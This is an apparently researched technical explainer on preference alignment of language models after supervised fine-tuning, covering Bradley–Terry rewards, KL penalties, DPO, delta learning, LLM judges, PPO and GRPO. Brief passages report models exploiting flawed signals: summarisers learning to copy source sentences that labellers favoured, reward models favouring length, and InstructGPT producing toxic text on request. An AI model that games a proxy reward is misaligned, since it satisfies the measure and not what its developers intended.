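# Preference Alignment of Large Language Models after Supervised Fine-Tuning

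## What preference alignment is and why it follows supervised fine-tuning

Preference alignment is a stage in training a large language model that starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and adjust the model's weights to make answers like the better one more likely. The stage is also called preference tuning or preference fine-tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

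Preference alignment follows two other training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, it may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually appear one after another (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts, and it begins to answer.

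### What SFT optimises

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability P(y | x) to every possible answer y. It computes this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Software then draws an answer from these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers.

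SFT takes a prompt with an example answer and minimises the negative log-probability of that answer. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the loss in its standard form:

L_SFT = −log P(y | x)

The loss for the three-token answer is −log 0.36, or about 1.02, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token in the example contributes to the update. This means SFT takes little compute and trains steadily. In one of Verma's runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. If those figures are per-token averages, as is usual, the typical probability the model assigned to the example's next token rose from about 28% to about 74%.

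### What imitation cannot convey

The SFT loss uses one example answer for each prompt. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of that answer must lower the combined probability of the others, but nothing in the data determines which of them should lose most. The data does not distinguish a nearly correct answer from a confident falsehood, since neither is the example.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes this problem in models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The imitation objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from minor ones, such as a poor choice of synonym. It also trains the model to put probability on every human-written example, including the bad ones. In one post, a nervous young man is about to go on his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach. The human-written summary in the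 dataset contains the phrase "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which muddles the story. A model trained by SFT left out that this was a first date, while a model trained on human feedback included both the first date and the cycling. All the summaries are fluent and on topic, but SFT would pull a model towards the muddled one because it is the one in the dataset.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that a model trained on text by many writers should be able to identify a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

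Verma adds that imitation is limited, since a perfect imitator only matches the demonstrator. The experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) support this for one 8-billion-parameter model. SFT on answers from other models helped only when those models were stronger than the one in training, whereas preference tuning helped even when the chosen answers came from weaker models. Preference tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers also improved the model more than SFT on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers. This comparison makes preference tuning look somewhat better than it is, because the figures come from the best-performing dataset in each group.

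The early work does not settle whether better demonstrations could achieve the same results as comparisons. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of its Reddit experiments, acknowledges that because of the cost, the team did not test what a similar budget would achieve if spent on high-quality demonstrations. Comparisons have a practical advantage, since people can often supply them when they cannot supply a demonstration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about robots. A person cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to do a backflip, but can recognise a good one.

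### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels show which answer was preferred, but not by how much. The chosen answer may be poor, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

To learn from such labels, a training method needs a rule that links the quality of answers to the choices people make. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each answer a score r, called its reward, and sets

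P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal rewards, the probability is 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries had an average reward of zero. For the same reason, comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot establish whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

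The model is a simplification. It predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap between scores grows, but people make careless errors at any gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to two deeper failures. People's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce, and preferences also differ from person to person.

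The second failure is hard to detect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and reports that two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all labellers share one scale of quality and every pair of answers has the same gap in quality, 73% agreement fits a gap of about 1.6, with each labeller picking the better answer 84% of the time. But the same agreement rate would result if 84% of labellers always favoured one kind of answer and 16% always favoured the other. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such groups, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

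### The policy, the reference model and why SFT comes first

Preference training borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. The policy, written π, is the language model in training, seen as a distribution over answers. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summed over all answers y

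The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the classic setup, training maximises the average reward of the policy's answers minus a KL penalty, which is this divergence multiplied by a number beta (β).

Beta sets the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Suppose only two answers exist, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy with probabilities of 90% and 10% gains 0.40 in average reward over the reference model, at a divergence of 0.37. A policy with 99% and 1% gains 0.49, at a divergence of 0.64. With beta at 1, the first policy scores slightly better than the reference model after the penalty, and the second scores worse. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the second policy scores higher than the first.

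Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind on which the reward estimates are reliable. Raheja and Pochhi at one point blame such collapse on penalties that are too strong, but a theorem they reproduce supports Stiennon and colleagues by showing that, without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer.

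Much of this process depends on SFT. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates the answers that people compare, provides the policy's starting weights, and serves as the reference model. When a public dataset's SFT model is unavailable, they first train a substitute on only the preferred answers.

SFT also comes first because a model learns little from comparing two useless answers. Verma saw a similar problem when training a search agent with reinforcement learning. Before SFT, the agent's queries were malformed, every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. After a short SFT pass over a few hundred well-formed examples, its attempts differed in score and it began to learn. SFT takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which is another reason to do it first. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9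 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

Preference alignment does not always follow SFT as a separate stage. Raheja and Pochhi describe Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, which combines the SFT loss and a preference loss in a single stage. Verma reports that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answers.

### How the three stages came together

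The method began outside language modeling in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which looked better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Comparison, reward fitting and policy training repeated in a loop, with no stage of imitating demonstrations.

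*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to pretrained language models and added the KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting away from natural language. Stiennon and colleagues added SFT as the first step. They fine-tuned a model on Reddit summaries, collected nearly 65,000 comparisons, and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then optimised the policy against that score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

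Ouyang and colleagues applied the same three stages to general instructions in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the reward model's data 33,000, while the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. This sequence became the standard pipeline. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues shortened it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

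### What "alignment" means here

In AI safety, "alignment" often means that a system's goals fit human values. Preference alignment more narrowly means fitting a model to preference data. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled the edge cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

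The labellers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The training instructions shaped the model, which mostly did as users asked, even where that could cause harm. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

A model can also fit its data well and still miss what its developers wanted. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers who were told only to ensure that summaries were accurate favoured sentences copied whole from the source, and the models learned to copy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy signal, which developers use because they cannot write human preferences as a loss function. Verma notes that the labels can also come from automated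 safety checks or from outcomes in a deployed product, so the preferences need not be human.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using documents that the system fetches when the question is asked and places in the prompt. A retriever searches a collection and returns candidate documents. A reranker scores them against the question and reorders them so that the most useful ones are included in the prompt. A language model, the generator, then writes the answer. In the notation above, the generator draws from P(y | x, d), where d is the retrieved documents. These documents may be irrelevant, wrong or in conflict with what the model memorised in pretraining. Early preference data contained few prompts like this. In the InstructGPT prompt collection, the categories that most clearly depend on a supplied text (closed question answering, summarisation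 and extraction) made up 8.7% of prompts.

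## How preference pairs are made

To make a preference dataset, developers choose prompts, collect candidate answers, have the answers judged, and turn the judgements into pairs. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, calls the last three steps response synthesis, preference evaluation and preference instantiation, and stresses that each limits the next. If the candidates for a prompt are nearly identical, even an excellent judge will find little difference between them.

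### Prompts and candidate answers

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) introduced a dataset that later open datasets often reuse. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public collections. About 40,000 come from collections of general chat instructions. Two of the six collections, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, contain questions that tend to elicit false answers from a model.

Badly written prompts weaken the data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the prompts in five open datasets and a reward model to score the answers. In most of the datasets, prompts with higher grades tended to have higher-scoring chosen answers. The language model graded 35% of the prompts in HelpSteer, one of the five, as average or worse, often because they lacked context or left the user's intent unclear.

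For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4. They included several sizes of the same model family so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers, since models in a family tend to write alike. Otherwise, a model trained on the data might learn the style of the stronger models instead of what makes their answers better.

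### Human raters

Human judgement is slow and expensive, and raters often disagree. When Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, any two students agreed on only 55% to 58% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance. *TaP* (2025), which also allowed ties, reports agreement near 80% on 300 prompts. Some of the difference is probably due to how similar the answers were in each study, since close pairs are harder to judge.

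People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their choices when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the results suggest that many labels on close pairs are not far from random.

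Rater errors do not always average out over many raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the inconsistent raters in two datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Human raters also struggle with material they cannot easily check. Song notes that agreement is often too low on complex reasoning and coding tasks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several labelling methods against human-verified labels. On tasks with objective answers, people without language-model tools matched 81% of those labels and a language model alone matched 75%. A language model guided by human labels, with relevant examples retrieved for each case, matched 93%. On subjective tasks the figures were 76%,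 63% and 84%, in the same order. People verified the reference labels, so the comparison may favour the methods that involve people.

### A language model as judge

A language model can label far more answers than a team of human raters, at much lower cost. The Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o to judge answers to 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3, its openly documented training recipe. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* estimates that this cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents per prompt.

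To make GPT-4's scores more consistent, Cui and colleagues had it score each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score. They also showed it all four answers to a prompt at once and required it to give reasons. Separately, they collected a single overall score for each answer, showing GPT-4 one answer at a time. On one set of human comparisons, a reward model trained with the detailed scores predicted 65.2% of people's choices, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the overall scores. On three other sets, the two models did about equally well.

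GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with their majority vote 69% of the time. GPT-4 was less reliable on mathematics, logic and code, where an expert's judgments of which answers were correct matched the human verdicts more closely than GPT-4's did.

Language models also agree with one another more often than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP*. This consistency doesn't show that their judgements are accurate, because the models may share biases. Song lists three documented biases of model judges, which favour answers from their own model family, answers that come first, and longer answers.

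Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers padded with filler. Three preferred the padded version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was cut off, so a preference for length is sometimes correct. Showing the answers in both orders is the usual remedy for order bias, but it reduced the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a test set designed to mislead judges.

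Developers also use reward models to label and filter pairs, and these models can favor either shorter or longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. One picked the correct answer 81% of the time when that answer was concise and 56% when it was wordy. Another picked it 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was wordy.

### Checking answers with a program

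A program can check answers to questions that have a definite answer. The developer samples several solutions and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. Checking is consistent and takes very little compute, but it works only for tasks such as mathematics and code. The program usually checks only the final result, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still passes.

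In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much correctness matters in preference pairs. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model, made four sets of pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. The trained model had scored about 71.1% on mathematics tests before DPO. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its score to 73.0%, the best of the four results. Preferring one incorrect solution to another gave the worst, 71.9%. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones improved the score slightly.

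Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. This is plausible, but it does not fully explain why reversed labels would help. With differences this small, some of the gain may come from preference training in general, regardless of the labels.

### From four answers to one pair

The example below follows UltraFeedback's scoring method, but the prompt and scores are invented. The prompt is "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon? Answer in two sentences."

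| Answer | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two correct sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: two sentences, wrongly claiming that the Moon does not rotate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |
| C: six correct paragraphs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 |
| D: one correct sentence that leaves out the cause | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, but C and D tie, which leaves five. UltraFeedback has a similar average of 5.3 pairs per prompt (340,025 pairs from 63,967 prompts). The Tülu 3 recipe pairs the highest-scoring answer, as chosen, with a lower-scoring one, as rejected. For example, a finished pair could contain the prompt, A as chosen and B as rejected. Standard DPO does not use the scores, so it treats A's 2.25-point lead over B the same as A's 0.75-point lead over C.

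The rejected answer determines what the model can learn from the pair. A and B differ mainly in accuracy, while A and C differ mainly in length. A judge that favors longer answers might give C the top score, which would make C the chosen answer and train the model to ignore the two-sentence limit. A program could check the sentence count but not the explanation.

### The delta learning hypothesis

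The cheapest approach is to take one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model in the same family, and label the larger model's answer as chosen without judging either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for this approach. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, called the delta, even if neither is better than what the model already writes. In that case, SFT on the same chosen answers would not help.

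The first controlled experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average was 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

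This result conflicts with a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). Under the theorem, a DPO update doesn't change the probability of an answer that could not have appeared in the data. The DPO-trained model was trained on no answer with more than three headings. The theorem cannot be literally true of a neural network, because all of the network's answers depend on the same weights.

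The second experiment tested general quality. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, so the drop with reversed labels is important evidence.

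The largest test kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced the preference data. The original answers came from a pool that included 70-billion-parameter models, while the new ones came from pairs of small models, and no judge ranked them.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
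| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

Training on the best small-model data gave slightly better results than training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated the small-model data's chosen answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. Generating chosen answers with a 3-billion-parameter model took about 6% of the original computation. When GPT-4o relabelled the best small-model pairs, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on those labels gave a similar average score of 62.9.

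The team then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model being trained worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model for the chosen answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, training it to avoid the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

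### Why two weak teachers might help

The paper also proves a version of the claim for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input x is a random point in d dimensions, and an unknown direction θ* determines its correct label, 0 or 1. A student model and two teachers each have their own direction. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between θ* and the directions of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. A higher cosine means higher accuracy.

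For each input, training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, the update therefore points along θ_c − θ_r, the difference between the teachers' directions, with both scaled to length one. Its component along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the stronger teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

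The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which can reinforce the student's own. The student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this overlap is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the student learns the teachers' errors.

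The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, labels that a flat boundary separates perfectly, and teachers whose errors point in random directions. The last assumption is the hardest to apply to language models, because they learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes.

### Objections to the size rule

Pan and colleagues dispute that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters most. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judge compares the trained model's answers with another model's. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers fixed raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

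The two studies partly agree. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also found smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. But it found little benefit from making those answers better than the trained model's own. Its best small-model data brought the AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.1, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best answers. The studies used different prompts and answers, so this comparison does not settle their disagreement.

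A more direct challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who looked only at bullet points could then guess the chosen answer with accuracy

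1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers use bullet points, guessing that the answer with bullet points was chosen, and picking at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs does not reduce this accuracy, so the policy can lower its loss by learning to use bullet points. When many models supply answers, those with a given habit are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the habit is a weaker predictor of which answer was chosen.

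Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, which came from many models and a language-model judge. Its average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When the answers to the same prompts came from a single pair of models instead, the score fell by 0.1 points on average across several pairings. Six other models also did worse when trained on single-pair data. Using answers from more models recovered some of the loss for most of the trained models, even without a judge.

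This conflicts with the earlier finding that single-pair data matched both the Tülu 3 data and the data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies trained different models and mostly used different pairs, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

The size rule also labels some pairs wrongly or for no clear reason. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked it against known answers. The larger models were right more often, by about 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks and 6 to 8 on reasoning. But in most pairs both answers were wrong, so the check could not show which was better. Training a stronger model on pairs from one family of search models made it slightly worse.

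*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how the team behind the open model Olmo 3 combined these methods. The team added weak models to the pool that its judge scored, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and also included pairs labelled by the size rule. The problems listed in the paper include length bias and models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

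### How good the open datasets are

Djuhera and colleagues compared five open datasets by training the same models on each with the same settings. The Tülu 3 data gave both of their main models the highest average score. It raised the Llama 3.1 8B-based model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while HelpSteer raised it to 50.4.

A separate reward model also provided a check on the labels. In four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth dataset contains only code, where faults are easier to spot, and had fewer conflicts. The reward model also makes mistakes, so its disagreement with 20% to 30% of the labels doesn't directly measure how many are wrong.

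Filtering on this signal still helped when the team combined it with other signals. They kept pairs with clear prompts, labels that matched the reward model's scores, and high-scoring chosen answers. The first version produced a higher average score than the Tülu 3 data but lower scores on code and instruction following, partly because the filters removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The team then added back about 20,000 pairs. The final set, UltraMix, was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and raised the Llama model's average to 56.0.

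### Choosing which pairs to make

Developers can also save money by training on fewer pairs. Lee and colleagues used a language model to rate how well each step of a solution followed from the last, and kept the 5,000 pairs whose two solutions differed most in rating. Training on these pairs worked at least as well as training on the full set of 16,500. *Less is More* (2025) reports strong results from using a quarter of the pairs generated during training.

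Filtering finished pairs saves training time, but not the computation used to generate and score the answers. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced DOTA, which selects prompts before generating answers to them. They argue that a wide gap in reward scores is a poor guide to a pair's value, since the model may already have learned that preference. DOTA instead uses the probabilities that the current model assigns to the two answers to estimate how much the pair would change the model. This estimate doesn't require running the reference model.

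DOTA works in rounds and generates answers for only a small subset of the prompts. In tests on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the total computation for generation and training to about a third, with no loss of performance across 13 tasks. Such methods need to be compared with random selection, which requires almost no computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested another selection method this way and found random selection hard to outperform.

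## Learning a reward and training against it

In the original method for learning from preference pairs, developers fit a reward model to the pairs, then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

The final layer of a language model converts an internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that has a single output. The model processes the prompt x and a complete answer y, and the new layer turns the representation at the last token into one number, r(x, y). Lambert describes this as the default design. The last token is suitable because its representation draws on all the text before it. The rest of the network usually starts from the SFT model's weights.

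The training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. It is the negative log-probability that this model gives to the label, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

L_RM = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to 1 − sigmoid(gap). This factor is 0.88 when the chosen answer trails by 2 and 0.12 when it leads by 2, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks incorrectly.

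Lambert notes that Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to this loss, requiring a larger gap in reward between the two responses for stronger preferences, and that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit shrank with scale.

Reward models overfit easily, so developers usually make only one pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update. This also saved computation, since the model processed each answer only once.

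The resulting scores match human choices about as often as people match each other. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. In the Reddit experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. They also found that the reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

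### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, the objective of average reward minus the KL penalty is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that π* is the best policy, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

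r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest at π*.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.5 |
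|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β at 1, the three products of reference probability and exp(reward) are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79. Dividing each product by that sum gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35, at a KL divergence of 0.32. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.76, but the divergence almost triples, to 0.92.

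Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. The optimum only reweights answers that the reference model could already produce, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

Developers cannot compute Z for a real model, because the sum covers every possible text. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approximate the optimum by sampling 8,192 answers per prompt and reweighting them. That works for an experiment but takes far too much computation for answering users' questions. Reinforcement learning instead moves the policy towards the optimum by changing its weights, without computing Z.

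### One update of PPO

The basic step in these reinforcement learning methods is simple. The policy writes an answer, and the update makes its tokens more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the result and the expectation is the advantage. PPO estimates the expectation with a value model, an additional network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. One round of PPO goes as follows:

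1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The software also charges the KL penalty at every token, as β times the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the value model's prediction from the reward that actually followed. This gives the token's advantage, A.
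4. The optimiser adjusts the policy to increase min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its stored one. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits.
5. The optimiser trains the value model to predict the rewards more accurately.

The clipping in step 4 limits how far one batch can move the policy. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a stored probability of 0.10. The token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. This lets developers reuse a batch of answers, which are slow to generate, for several optimisation steps.

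The reward model gives unpredictable scores to answers that hit the length limit and stop mid-sentence. Lambert recommends scoring only finished answers and giving the others a penalty.

### GRPO and the memory it saves

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

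A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate one for each token. GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO, but its standard version puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards.

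Dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial difference in reward, which may be noise, count as much as a large one. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training a search agent with and without the division. The run that only subtracted the mean scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, while the run that also divided by the standard deviation scored 49.7 to 58.7. Lambert points out, however, that without the division, very hard questions, where only one or two answers succeed, have less influence.

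In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert counts four models in a PPO run: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the frozen reference model. GRPO needs only three. It saves more memory than that count suggests because, in a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's records, while a frozen model takes about 2. If all the models have 8 billion parameters, PPO needs about 288 gigabytes and GRPO about 160, not including the memory used to generate answers. Verma also puts the saving at close to half.

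In return, GRPO needs several answers to every prompt. It does not clearly produce better models than PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default, but could match it after tuning. The main reasons to use GRPO are therefore that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

### The summarisation and InstructGPT results

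Stiennon and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that this method could beat imitation on a language task. They kept 123,169 Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range meant to limit the effect of length. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this method to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger.

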